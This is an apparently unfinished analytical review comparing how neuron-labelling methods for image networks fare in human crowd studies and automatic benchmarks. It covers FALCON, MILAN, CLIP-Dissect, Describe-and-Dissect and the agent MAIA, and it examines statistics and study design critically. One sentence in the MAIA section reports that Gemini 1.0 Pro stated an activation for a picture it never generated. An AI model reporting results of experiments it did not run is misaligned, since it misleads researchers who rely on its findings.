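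FALCON requires a neuron to have more than ten strong images, using a threshold 16 standard deviations above the mean. The share of neurons that qualify varies widely between networks. In ResNet-50 it was 25.63 per cent after training with BYOL and 21.92 per cent with SimCLR, two methods that don't use class labels. In the ordinary version, trained with class labels, it was 0.68 per cent, or about 14 of 2,048 neurons. If the same threshold applied to the vote, most of the 115 neurons must have come from elsewhere.

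Kalibhat and colleagues devote a section of the paper to this restriction. They found that, for most neurons, the images that activate them most strongly have no obvious theme. This includes some neurons that pass the threshold, one of which responds strongly to both mushrooms and water towers. To address this, they label groups of neurons that are active together. The restriction did not necessarily favour FALCON in the vote, because all three methods labelled the same neurons and clear neurons are easier for every method to label. But the 86 per cent applies only to a minority of neurons, and nobody has shown that FALCON would keep its lead on the rest.

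MILAN may also have been at a disadvantage because FALCON's developers, Kalibhat and colleagues, mainly study networks trained without class labels, and the vision transformer was the only such network MILAN learned from. The usual complaint that MILAN does worse on unfamiliar networks may therefore apply here, although *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* presents the method as portable and independent of the model it describes. Kalibhat and colleagues worry that labels learned from annotated data may not generalise, but they treat this as a weakness of such methods, not as a limit on their own comparison.

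That is fair from the point of view of a user with a new network, who would face the same problem, but less fair as a test of how well MILAN can do on networks like those it learned from. MILAN and Network Dissection both need an activation map, which a number in a final representation does not have. In a ResNet, each of these numbers is the average of one channel in the last convolutional layer, so Kalibhat and colleagues could have run both methods on that channel, but they do not describe this step.

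### A test with generated images puts FALCON last

A year later, an automatic test produced almost the opposite result for FALCON. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object in *CoSy* that human studies usually test a label against the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which may not represent its overall behaviour. FALCON's vote is a partial exception, since workers also saw images that activated the neuron weakly. Their benchmark, also called CoSy, uses no human judges. An image generator makes 50 pictures from a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label. The network then processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs. If the label is good, the generated pictures should activate the neuron more than the control photographs do.

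CoSy has two scores. Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the neuron's activations on the control photographs and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ its activations on the generated pictures. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j], \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar{b}-\bar{a}}{s_a}$$

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MAD, the mean activation difference, is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the two sets of images, in units of $s_a$, the standard deviation over the photographs. As a check, Kopf and colleagues scored class names on the output neurons of ResNet-18, where the correct label is known. Correct names had an average AUC of 0.98, and random names had an average of 0.47.

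The main benchmark covers 50 random neurons from a late layer of each of four networks. It includes INVERT, which builds labels by joining a dataset's class names with "and", "or" and "not", and chooses the combination with the highest AUC on real images. The table gives the average AUC.

| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
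| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has an advantage on AUC because it optimises that metric. CLIP-Dissect came first on MAD for the three convolutional networks. Kopf and colleagues describe Network Dissection but did not score it.

FALCON appears only in a separate comparison across the layers of ResNet-18, where it came last, below MILAN. Its AUC was under 0.5, so pictures made from its labels activated the neurons no more than ordinary photographs did. To get 50 random neurons per layer, Kopf and colleagues had set FALCON's eligibility thresholds to zero, so it had to label neurons it would normally skip. They also repeated the test with the original thresholds, which left only 7, 5 and 15 neurons in layers 2, 3 and 4. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect still scored high on MAD, above MILAN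 and FALCON. Removing the thresholds therefore doesn't fully explain FALCON's poor result, although the repeat test covered only 27 neurons.

FALCON's labels are six times as popular as MILAN's in one test and close to random in the other, probably because the two tests measure quite different things. A worker looking at Group A can already see a dog, so the label doesn't need the word "dog", and FALCON deletes it if Group B shows dogs too. An image generator has only the words, and given "shaggy" and "coat", it might well produce a picture of clothing. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) blame the cropping instead, arguing that crops are often uninterpretable and lead to misleading or overly broad descriptions. The two explanations are compatible, and neither paper tests them separately on FALCON.

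MILAN's scores are also low partly because it often produces labels such as "white areas" or "nothing", which Kopf and colleagues acknowledge are hard for an image generator to draw.

The top of CoSy's 2024 ranking is now out of date. Zaigrajew and colleagues reran the benchmark with their own labeller, LINE, in which a language model proposes labels and an image generator helps to test them over several rounds. LINE's AUC averaged 0.95 over six combinations of network and training data, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. A software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect on the two vision transformers. On the four convolutional networks, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 0.83, compared with 0.89 for CLIP-Dissect.

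LINE used the same image generator as the benchmark. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its score fell but stayed ahead of the other methods. They also note that neither AUC nor MAD passes all the sanity checks proposed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They did not test FALCON again.

No human study appears to have compared FALCON with CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect or MAIA. Bai and colleagues left FALCON out of their crowd experiment and show only a figure of example labels. They object that it relies on crops and that a list of words cannot express as much as a phrase. Both objections are plausible, but they did not test either one with human raters.

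## Ratings and votes on ten images: CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect

For both CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, crowd workers judged whether a label fit the ten images that activate the neuron most. In the CLIP-Dissect study, they rated one label on its own. In the Describe-and-Dissect study, they rated labels from four methods and then picked the best, and Describe-and-Dissect beat the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, by more than two to one. Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng worked on both methods, so it is unlikely that anyone ran the earlier one carelessly.

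### CLIP-Dissect against random words

Oikarinen and Weng first had two evaluators rate labels for 500 random neurons, 50 from each of five layers in both a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The evaluators saw each neuron's ten top-activating images and answered "yes" (scored as 1) if the label described most of them well, or "maybe" (0.5) if it fit about half of them or fit most but was too generic. "No" scored 0.

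The average was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng report this as a good match for 65.5 per cent of the neurons, but many "maybe" answers could produce the same average with fewer good matches. The two evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4 per cent of the neurons and opposite answers ("yes" and "no") for only 2.4 per cent.

Oikarinen and Weng later ran a larger study on Mechanical Turk. They finished it too late for the conference version of their paper, so they put it in an appendix to a later version. They took 200 random neurons from each of the same ten layers, or the whole layer if it was smaller, for about 1,500 neurons in total. Three workers rated each label from 1 to 5 and were paid five cents per rating. The table lists the mean ratings by layer, from earliest to deepest.

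| Layer | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 3.90 | 3.83 |
| Layer 1 | 3.48 | 3.58 |
| Layer 2 | 3.41 | 3.56 |
| Layer 3 | 3.38 | 3.33 |
| Layer 4 | 3.50 | 3.71 |

The overall average rating was 3.57, slightly closer to "agree" than to "neither agree nor disagree". Workers agreed most with labels for neurons near the network's input, which tend to respond to something simple like a colour, and near its output, which tend to respond to something easy to name like a kind of object.

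Crowd workers in this study rated only CLIP-Dissect's labels and, as a control, random words. For each of ten neurons per layer, they rated a word drawn at random from CLIP-Dissect's list of 20,000, and the average rating was 2.61. The paper compares CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection and MILAN only through automatic scores and examples that Oikarinen and Weng colour-coded themselves.

A random English word should almost never describe ten related photographs, so careful workers would have rated it close to 1. Many workers must have agreed without looking closely or been reluctant to disagree, so the lowest score to expect in practice is about 2.6. CLIP-Dissect scored about one point higher.

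### Four labels for the same ten images

The larger comparison is in *Describe-and-Dissect* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the paper that Bai and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The comparison is their main evidence about neurons in the middle of a network, because they had already found that labeling every neuron "depictions" scored higher than every program on similarity to human descriptions.

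Describe-and-Dissect used the same two networks as Oikarinen and Weng but left out conv1, the layer where workers had liked CLIP-Dissect's labels best. It sampled neurons at random from the other four layers, 200 per layer in ResNet-50 and 50 per layer in ResNet-18, for a total of 1,000. The probing dataset combined Broden with ImageNet's validation images. The comparison used the most capable version of MILAN, trained on the full set of human descriptions.

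Three workers judged each neuron, and each earned eight cents per response. Workers had to be in the United States and have more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98 per cent. Each worker saw the ten images, rated all four labels from 1 to 5 and then chose the label that best matched the set.

| Labeller | ResNet-50 votes | ResNet-50 mean rating | ResNet-18 votes | ResNet-18 mean rating |
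|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 50.89% | 4.15 | 54.67% | 4.14 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 23.11% | 3.67 | 19.39% | 3.52 |
| MILAN | 13.29% | 3.21 | 13.32% | 3.14 |
| Network Dissection | 12.71% | 3.14 | 12.62% | 3.33 |

Describe-and-Dissect got 2.2 times as many votes as CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 and 2.8 times as many on ResNet-18. Its mean rating was higher by 0.48 points on ResNet-50 and 0.62 on ResNet-18, on a scale that spans four points.

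The random-word result suggests that half a point is not a small difference. If random words would also have averaged 2.61 here, CLIP-Dissect scored 1.06 points above them on ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect 1.54, MILAN 0.6 and Network Dissection 0.5. This calculation is rough, because Bai and colleagues included no random words and ratings vary between studies. CLIP-Dissect averaged 3.44 on these four layers of ResNet-50 in its developers' study and 3.67 in this one. Comparisons between labels that the same workers rated side by side are much more reliable.

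Describe-and-Dissect had the highest rating and the most votes in all eight layers, but its lead varied a good deal.

| Network and layer | Describe-and-Dissect rating | CLIP-Dissect rating | Lead in points | Ratio of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Layer 1 | 4.16 | 3.63 | 0.53 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-50, Layer 2 | 4.07 | 3.55 | 0.52 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-50, Layer 3 | 4.14 | 3.66 | 0.48 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-50, Layer 4 | 4.21 | 3.82 | 0.39 | 2.0 |
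| ResNet-18, Layer 1 | 4.18 | 3.39 | 0.79 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-18, Layer 2 | 4.22 | 3.45 | 0.77 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-18, Layer 3 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 0.62 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-18, Layer 4 | 4.10 | 3.77 | 0.33 | 2.0 |

In both networks, Describe-and-Dissect's rating lead is smallest in Layer 4, the deepest layer, mainly because CLIP-Dissect's ratings were higher there. Describe-and-Dissect's own ratings barely changed. This may be because deep neurons often respond to kinds of object, which a single noun can describe well. In early layers, CLIP-Dissect tends to name an object when the neuron responds to its colour or pattern. Oikarinen and Weng give two examples from another network, ResNet-152. A neuron labelled "underwater" probably responds to blue, and one labelled "zebra" probably responds to stripes.

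Chance doesn't explain the overall result. The standard errors on the ResNet-50 ratings are between 0.04 and 0.07, so a lead of half a point is several times the uncertainty. The lead of 0.33 in Layer 4 of ResNet-18 is less secure because it is only about two and a half times its standard error, and that standard error wrongly treats three ratings of the same neuron as independent.

### How half a point becomes two to one

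A small but consistent lead in ratings can produce a large lead in votes. Suppose 100 workers compare labels A and B. Seventy give A a 4 and B a 3, and the other thirty do the reverse. A's mean rating is 3.7 and B's is 3.3, a lead of 0.4 points. If everyone votes for the label they rated higher, A wins by 70 votes to 30, or 2.3 to one.

The same arithmetic works for other leads. If a worker's two ratings never differ by more than one point and ties split evenly, a mean lead of $g$ points gives A a share of

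$$\frac{1+g}{2}$$

of the votes that go to either A or B. A lead of 0.48 would then produce 74 per cent, or 2.8 votes to one. On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect actually got 69 per cent of the votes that went to it or CLIP-Dissect. The real figure is lower probably because some ratings differed by two points or more. A three-point gap adds three times as much to the average as a one-point gap, but it still produces only one vote.

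A half-point lead in ratings is therefore consistent with a two-to-one vote, and "twice as likely to be chosen" doesn't mean "twice as good". CLIP-Dissect's average rating was closer to "agree" than to "neither", so workers probably saw at least one other label they found tolerable on most neurons.

Ratings and votes can rank labellers differently, because a labeller whose labels are usually acceptable can be rated well even if its labels are rarely anyone's favourite. On ResNet-18, Network Dissection had a higher mean rating than MILAN (3.33 to 3.14) but slightly fewer votes. In Layer 1 of that network, it also had a higher mean rating than CLIP-Dissect (3.56 to 3.39) but a smaller share of the votes (15 per cent to 20 per cent).

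Near-synonyms also complicate the vote. One ResNet-50 neuron got the labels "snake" from CLIP-Dissect, "Snakes" from MILAN and "snake sightings" from Describe-and-Dissect. A worker looking at ten pictures of snakes could agree with all three but had to vote for one, so the choice would depend on taste in wording. Ratings work better here because a worker can give all three labels a 5.

### The answers that Bai and colleagues dropped

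Bai and colleagues kept a response only if the label chosen as best was also the one that the worker had rated highest, or tied for highest. This left 1,744 of 2,400 responses for ResNet-50 and 443 of 600 for ResNet-18, so they discarded 27 per cent of the data. (The ResNet-18 percentages by layer fit 428 votes and not 443, a small discrepancy that the paper doesn't explain.)

The rule is a sensible but weak check for careless workers. Someone who gives every label the same rating always passes. Someone who picks all four ratings and the final answer at random passes 36 per cent of the time, because ties for the highest rating are common on a five-point scale. If every dropped response came from such random clicking, about a fifth of the responses kept would also be random. These would pull all four vote shares towards 25 per cent. Describe-and-Dissect's share on ResNet-50 would then be about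 58 per cent among attentive workers, rather than 51.

An attentive worker's two answers could also differ, because the rating question was whether a label accurately describes most of the images, while the final question was which label is the best match. A worker might give "patterned items" a 5 because it fits all ten images and "quilts" a 4 because it fits eight, then pick "quilts" because it is more informative. These answers are consistent, but the filter would delete them. If Describe-and-Dissect's labels were often the broader ones, the filter would have removed some of the votes in which a narrower label beat them.

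The paper doesn't report how the dropped votes were divided, so readers can't tell how much this mattered. If they had split evenly between the four labellers, Describe-and-Dissect would have 44 per cent of all 2,400 ResNet-50 votes and CLIP-Dissect 24 per cent, a smaller lead of 1.8 to one.

The same workers gave the ratings and the votes in the same sitting, and the filter removed any response in which the two disagreed. The votes therefore add little evidence beyond the ratings, except for the workers' choices when labels tied.

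### Images and a question that suited the winner

Bai and colleagues ranked the images by mean activation, as both Describe-and-Dissect and CLIP-Dissect do. They acknowledge that ranking by maximum activation would probably have been better for MILAN, and that no choice of images would be fair to every method. In their limitations section, they advise readers to take the crowd results "with a grain of salt".

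MILAN had a second, possibly bigger disadvantage because the workers saw no highlighting. It learned from images in which the active regions were highlighted, and it describes those regions. Bai and colleagues left out the highlighting on the grounds that their method already crops the active regions, but the crops help the captioning model, and the workers apparently saw whole images. Without highlighting, it is hard to judge a label like "Edges of objects" or "Brighter areas in objects". Network Dissection also chooses its labels by matching regions, and raters in the 2017 study of its labels did see highlighted patches.

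CLIP-Dissect used the same ranking of images as Describe-and-Dissect, but it chose its word from more images than the ten that workers saw. In practice, its SoftWPMI score uses a neuron's top 100 images. The probability that an image belongs to the neuron's set of highly activating images falls only from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth, so the top ten had only about a tenth of the influence on CLIP-Dissect's choice of word. Describe-and-Dissect writes its candidates from a short list of captions for the strongest images and crops. If a neuron's top ten images share something that the next ninety lack, Describe-and-Dissect can name it and CLIP-Dissect probably won't.

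The ninety images are arguably the better guide to the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng compared CLIP-Dissect's labels with images from further down the ranking, for neurons that were especially easy to interpret according to their method. The labels fit images from the top 0.1 per cent quite well, but images from the top 1 and 5 per cent were often only loosely related to them, although colour labels fit better than object labels. The ten images in the crowd studies came from a probing dataset of more than 50,000, so workers judged labels on less than 0.02 per cent of it. When Oikarinen and colleagues later had workers judge images from the whole range of activation, Describe-and-Dissect did no better than CLIP-Dissect.

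The wording of the question also suits Describe-and-Dissect. The method prompts GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a short label that represents "most, not necessarily all" of the similarities between the captions, and workers then rated whether the label accurately describes most of the ten images. The two tasks are nearly the same, much as workers in FALCON's vote had to make the contrast that FALCON itself makes. The labels often read like titles for a set of pictures ("water and nature scenes", "animal and human portraits"), which is an advantage when the question is about a set of pictures, even though "water" might describe the neuron equally well.

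Joining two things with "and" also helps a label. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Bai and colleagues note that their program can cover these with longer labels and conjunctions. The workers' preference seems justified here, because a one-word label has to leave something out. But a conjunction also makes a label broader, and workers can't tell from ten strongly activating images whether it is too broad.

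### Accuracy on neurons with a known answer

The correct label for a neuron in a classifier's last layer is its class name, so these neurons give a partial check on whether workers preferred Describe-and-Dissect because it was more accurate. Bai and colleagues tested the last layer of ResNet-50 but compared Describe-and-Dissect only with MILAN. They thought it would be unfair to include CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection, whose fixed concept sets can contain the class name or something close to it.

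Oikarinen and Weng had run the same test on the same layer, and the MILAN scores in the two papers are identical, so the results can be combined. Both papers measure the cosine similarity between the label and the class name, using text vectors from CLIP and mpnet.

| Labeller | CLIP cosine | mpnet cosine |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.7080 | 0.2788 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.7598 | 0.4588 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 20,000 common words | 0.7900 | 0.5257 |

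CLIP-Dissect was closer to the correct answer on both measures, though Describe-and-Dissect beat it easily in the crowd study. The objection about concept sets would be decisive if CLIP-Dissect had chosen from a list of ImageNet's class names, which gave it a CLIP cosine of 0.99. The objection is weaker when the list contains common English words, which CLIP-Dissect normally uses and most users would probably give it.

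Some of the gap comes from style. Describe-and-Dissect labeled the "hummingbird" neuron "hummingbird sightings", and the extra word lowers the similarity score without making the label wrong. Its label for the Ibizan hound neuron, "dogs and their activities", does lose information, but a worker who saw ten pictures of Ibizan hounds could still agree strongly that it describes most of them. The test therefore suggests that agreement on ten images is not a good measure of precision, though it doesn't prove that CLIP-Dissect is more accurate in the middle layers, where the crowd study took place.

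Bai and colleagues describe similar failures in the middle layers. One neuron in Layer 3 seemed to have no single theme, and the program gave it the general label "patterned items". Another probably responds to animal ears, but its label didn't mention ears and added that the animals were resting. Zaigrajew and colleagues also complain that the program's labels are too broad, and give "various perched creatures" as an example.

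### What the parts of Describe-and-Dissect contribute

Bai and colleagues compared versions of Describe-and-Dissect in a test with 400 ratings. Using generated images to select one of the five candidate labels raised the mean rating from 3.84 to 3.97, with no change in Layer 1. This gain of 0.13 points is about a quarter of the program's lead over CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50, but it is also roughly as large as its margin of error, if the ratings varied as much as in the main study.

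The exact selection method seems to matter even less. Volunteers who didn't know which method had produced each label rated the results of three scoring rules on 50 neurons from each of ResNet-50's four layers. The average ratings were 3.95 for a simple mean of the image ranks, 3.91 for the squared ranks of the best five images, and 3.93 for the combined rule that the program uses.

The volunteers also judged whether each neuron was interpretable. Two evaluations per neuron should have produced 400 evaluations, but only 276 remained after Bai and colleagues removed the neurons that volunteers had called uninterpretable. Workers in the main study had to rate labels for every neuron, yet their average rating for Describe-and-Dissect on ResNet-50, 4.15, was higher than the volunteers' average for the neurons that remained. Like the 2.61 for random words, this also suggests that paid workers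 agree with labels rather easily.

If selection explains only a small part of the lead, most of the lead must come from the captions and GPT's summary of them. Bai and colleagues came close to separating these two in an experiment that replaced the captioning model with CLIP, which picked one word per image from the 20,000-word list that CLIP-Dissect uses. GPT then summarised the words. For last-layer neurons, the resulting labels were almost as similar to the class names as the full program's labels, with a CLIP cosine similarity of 0.7583 against 0.7598. For the middle layers, they judged from examples that single words left out too much and made the final labels worse.

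That judgement is plausible, but crowd workers never rated this version. A vote between it and ordinary CLIP-Dissect would have been very useful, because both start from the same vocabulary but only this version produces a phrase. Without that vote, we can't tell whether people preferred Describe-and-Dissect's labels for the image features they describe or for GPT's wording.

### Newer labellers and automatic scores

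More recent papers have proposed alternatives to Describe-and-Dissect without repeating this kind of study. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, introduce SIEVE, which first skips neurons that aren't clearly selective for particular images. For each remaining neuron, it clusters crops from the 20 images that activate the neuron most strongly and uses CLIP to choose two concepts per cluster. It then generates pictures of each concept and discards the concept if its pictures don't reliably activate the neuron. Ji and colleagues compare SIEVE with all the labellers discussed so far except MAIA, but report only automatic scores, not human ratings or votes.

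Their main score is the activation rate, the share of pictures generated from a neuron's label that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of real images do. On the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, SIEVE scored 86 per cent, CLIP-Dissect 58 and Describe-and-Dissect 51. FALCON and MILAN both scored about 46, and Network Dissection 45.

SIEVE's result is hard to compare with the others because Ji and colleagues remove its weaker concepts with the same measure they use to score it. The comparison between the older programs doesn't have this problem. In it, CLIP-Dissect scores higher than Describe-and-Dissect, the reverse of their order in the crowd study. This is slightly surprising because Describe-and-Dissect is the only older program in this comparison that tests its candidates on generated images before choosing one.

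Describe-and-Dissect also did better than CLIP-Dissect on a different automatic score, which matches the crowd workers' judgments. Zaigrajew and colleagues measured the correlation between a neuron's activation on real images and how well its label fits those images, as scored by SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP. The average correlations across four convolutional networks were tiny, at 0.058 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.032 for CLIP-Dissect. Describe-and-Dissect was ahead on all four networks, though its lead on the ImageNet version of ResNet-18 was very small. On the same neurons, CLIP-Dissect had the better average on tests with generated images. This may be because SigLIP can match a phrase like "colorful nature scenes" to real photographs more easily than an image generator can turn it into the one picture that activates the neuron, but Zaigrajew and colleagues did not test this explanation.

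## An interpretability agent against MILAN and human experts: MAIA

Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA's labels with MILAN's and with labels that researchers wrote using MAIA's tools. For artificial neurons with a known correct label, crowd workers preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's by 73 per cent to 27, and split almost evenly between MAIA's and the researchers'. For real neurons, crowd workers predicted behaviour best from the researchers' labels, then from MAIA's, then from MILAN's. Four of the seven people who developed MAIA had also worked on MILAN, so they knew how to run it.

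### What happens in a run

*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an article from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that developed MAIA, describes one run. The neuron's top-activating images showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA hypothesized that the neuron might respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties, and generated and edited pictures to test each possibility separately. When it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the activation rose. The face already had a chin and an expression, so the increase suggests that the neuron responds to neckwear.

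The article doesn't give the activation values or the final label. MAIA's instructions require it to keep experimenting until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis on its list. Its description should be selective ("dogs running on the grass", not just "dog") and complete, with "OR" between unrelated concepts. The instructions include "wheels on cars" as an example of a good short label.

MAIA sometimes draws the wrong conclusion from an experiment. In one run, it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more strongly than the top-activating photographs did. It ran no further tests and gave the neuron a label specific to that picture.

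Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but MAIA's instructions may encourage it. MAIA is told to update its hypotheses only if activations are higher than in previous experiments. The experiment log can also include a reminder to continue if activations are below a threshold set by the top-activating photographs. A single picture that activates the neuron very strongly is enough to beat the previous experiments and exceed the threshold.

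The image tools cause other mistakes. Stable Diffusion sometimes gets a prompt like "a flagpole without a flag" wrong, and the editing program may remove the wrong object or change too much of the picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore tell MAIA to ask for replacements instead of removals, which helps but doesn't always work. A bad edit can mislead MAIA, which may treat the result as evidence about the picture it requested rather than the one it tested.

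They also tried two other models in place of GPT-4V, and both did much worse. Gemini 1.0 Pro tested a picture of a dog on grass, then reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat that it had never generated. The open model LLaVA-Next often wrote code that didn't run. Open models have apparently become more usable since then, as *AnyBottle* runs its compact MAIA on local models. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), the newer GPT-4o still produced no description on the first attempt for roughly 10 to 20 per cent of neurons.

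### Artificial neurons with a known label

Rott Shaham and colleagues built their artificial neurons from two existing programs. Grounding DINO finds objects that match a piece of text, and SAM traces an object's outline. For a "tail" neuron, Grounding DINO draws boxes around anything in an image that looks like a tail and scores how well each box matches the word "tail". Low-scoring boxes are discarded. The score serves as the neuron's activation, and SAM's outline as the active region. MAIA can then run the same experiments on this neuron as on a real one.

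They took the concepts from MILANNOTATIONS and made three types of neuron.

| Type of neuron | Number in the paper's list | Example | When it responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single concept | 45 | stripes | whenever the concept is present |
| Either of two concepts | 24 | truck or train | when at least one is present |
| Conditional | 19 | dog, given a leash | to the first concept, but only if the second is present |

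(The paper gives the total as 85, although its list has 88 entries.)

The 15 top-activating images for each neuron came from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. MILAN and MAIA labelled the neurons, and human experts labelled a quarter of them. Ten crowd workers then judged which description in each pair was closer to the correct label, earning ten cents per judgement. Workers had to be in the United States, have at least 10,000 approved tasks, and have an approval rate of at least 99 per cent.

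The last two columns below show 95 per cent margins of error calculated from the sample sizes. The smaller margin applies if every judgement was independent, and the larger applies if the ten workers always agreed about a neuron, so that only the number of neurons counts. The true margin is probably between them.

| Comparison | Share of choices | Neurons | Judgements | Smaller margin | Larger margin |
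|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA over MILAN | 73% | 85 | 850 | ±3 points | ±9 points |
| MAIA over experts | 53% | about 21 | about 210 | ±7 points | ±21 points |
| Experts over MILAN | 83% | about 21 | about 210 | ±5 points | ±16 points |

The paper's own margins are far smaller, at 0.04, 0.1 and 0.05 points. They can't be right, because a margin of 0.04 points on a share of 73 per cent would require nearly five million judgements. A missing square root may explain the error. As proportions, the margins are 0.0004, 0.001 and 0.0005, and their square roots are 0.020, 0.032 and 0.022. These are close to the standard errors expected from samples of this size (0.015, 0.034 and 0.026).

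Both wins over MILAN still hold after the correction, but it affects the comparison between MAIA and the experts. Rott Shaham and colleagues write that judges slightly preferred MAIA's labels to the experts', but a three-point lead in either direction is well within the margin of error.

Experts beat MILAN by 4.9 votes to one and MAIA beat it by 2.7 to one, which suggests that the experts' labels were better than MAIA's. If the votes reflected a single scale of quality, the experts should have beaten MAIA by about 1.8 to one, or 64 per cent of the votes, but they got 47 per cent. The difference could be due to chance, or to the experts having labelled only a quarter of the neurons that MAIA and MILAN did.

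### What a known label is worth

The workers had a correct label to compare against, so the choice of pictures could not sway them towards one method. This avoids the main weakness of the votes on Describe-and-Dissect and FALCON.

The test still only measures which of two labels is closer. In the paper's example, the correct label is "tail" and the competing descriptions are "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". Almost anyone would choose the first description, although it is too narrow for a neuron that responds to any tail. A description can add wrong details and still win if the other one misses the concept.

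MILAN was at a disadvantage on the either-or neurons. MAIA and the experts were instructed to join unrelated concepts with "OR", the same form as the correct labels, while MILAN writes a single phrase. The choice of top images may have made this worse. If the detector is more confident about trucks than about trains, all 15 images could show trucks, and MILAN has no other evidence, whereas MAIA could test trains. The paper gives one win rate for all three types of neuron, so it isn't clear how much of MAIA's lead comes from the either-or neurons. In MILAN's favour, the concepts came from the same set of human descriptions it was trained on.

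The larger problem is that the artificial neurons are much tidier than real ones. Each has a short, accurate description because Rott Shaham and colleagues started from the description and built the neuron to match. Kalibhat and colleagues found that the top images for most real neurons have no obvious theme. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't imitate neurons that detect edges or respond to a general shape, such as the spokes-around-a-hub pattern shared by flowers and bicycle wheels. They also had to leave out any concept that the detector couldn't find reliably.

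Even the correct label describes only what the detector is supposed to find. If the "tail" neuron also responds to ropes, an agent that correctly reports this may lose votes. Rott Shaham and colleagues checked by hand that the programs could find and outline every concept, which makes missed objects less likely but doesn't rule out false detections.

Rott Shaham and colleagues explain on their project page that these neurons are part of a wider effort to build test systems with a known structure, which began with a benchmark called FIND. The neurons seem most useful as a minimum standard. A labeller that can't recognise an artificial stripe detector is unlikely to do well on real neurons, but one that can may still mislabel neurons in the middle layers of a ResNet.

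### Experts write labels for real neurons

In the next test, people wrote labels but did not judge them. Rott Shaham and colleagues recruited eight interpretability researchers who knew Python and gave them the same instructions and tools as MAIA. The eight researchers wrote their own programs, looked at the results and returned a description and a label in MAIA's format.

MAIA labelled 100 neurons in each of three networks: ResNet-152, the vision transformer DINO and the ResNet-50 inside CLIP. The experts labelled a quarter of the neurons in each layer, about 75, with one expert per neuron. The median neuron took seven rounds of experiments, and the most difficult took 39.

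The scoring was automatic. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated pictures. For the label "intricate masks", one prompt in the first group described a Venetian mask, and one in the second described a red bus. Another copy of GPT-4 then looked at all the prompts for a neuron together and picked the seven that best fit each label and the seven that fit it worst. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 drew the pictures, and the network processed them.

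A good label leads GPT-4 to pick pictures that activate the neuron strongly. The shared pool also helps expose incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to both trains and dogs but its label mentions only trains, GPT-4 may pick a picture of a dog as unrelated, and the neuron will respond to it.

The table gives the average activation on the matching pictures, with the average on the unrelated pictures in brackets. It includes CLIP-Dissect, which Rott Shaham and colleagues also scored.

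| Source of labels | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP's ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 (1.42) | 1.03 (−0.32) | 2.79 (1.74) |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 (1.14) | 0.44 (−0.20) | 3.36 (1.55) |
| MAIA | 3.50 (1.33) | 1.93 (0.54) | 3.41 (1.75) |
| Experts | 4.15 (1.34) | 1.97 (−0.23) | 3.29 (1.89) |

MAIA's labels led to stronger activations than MILAN's on all three networks. The experts came first on ResNet-152, while MAIA was slightly ahead of them on CLIP's network. On DINO, the published averages put the two about level, but those averages don't match the paper's figures for each layer. Averaging the layer figures, weighted by the number of neurons, gives the experts about 2.8 instead of 1.97, and MAIA about −0.22 instead of 0.54 on unrelated pictures. If the layer figures are correct, the experts had a clear lead on DINO.

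Neurons also differ in how strongly they activate, so a few with high values can dominate an average. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for the two ResNets after dividing each neuron's activations by their 95th percentile. On ResNet-152, the experts scored 2.34 and MAIA 1.63. On CLIP's network, the experts scored 1.40, below both MAIA (1.90) and MILAN (1.53). Rott Shaham and colleagues say the results follow the same trends as the raw averages, but MILAN was well behind the experts on the raw averages for CLIP's network. With about 25 expert labels per network, a handful of neurons could easily change the order.

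MAIA's lead over MILAN comes almost entirely from deep layers. On ResNet-152, nearly all of the lead comes from the 30 neurons from the last block, where MAIA scored 7.10 and MILAN 5.41. In each of the three earlier blocks, their scores differed by at most 0.04.

### Crowd workers predict activations from the labels

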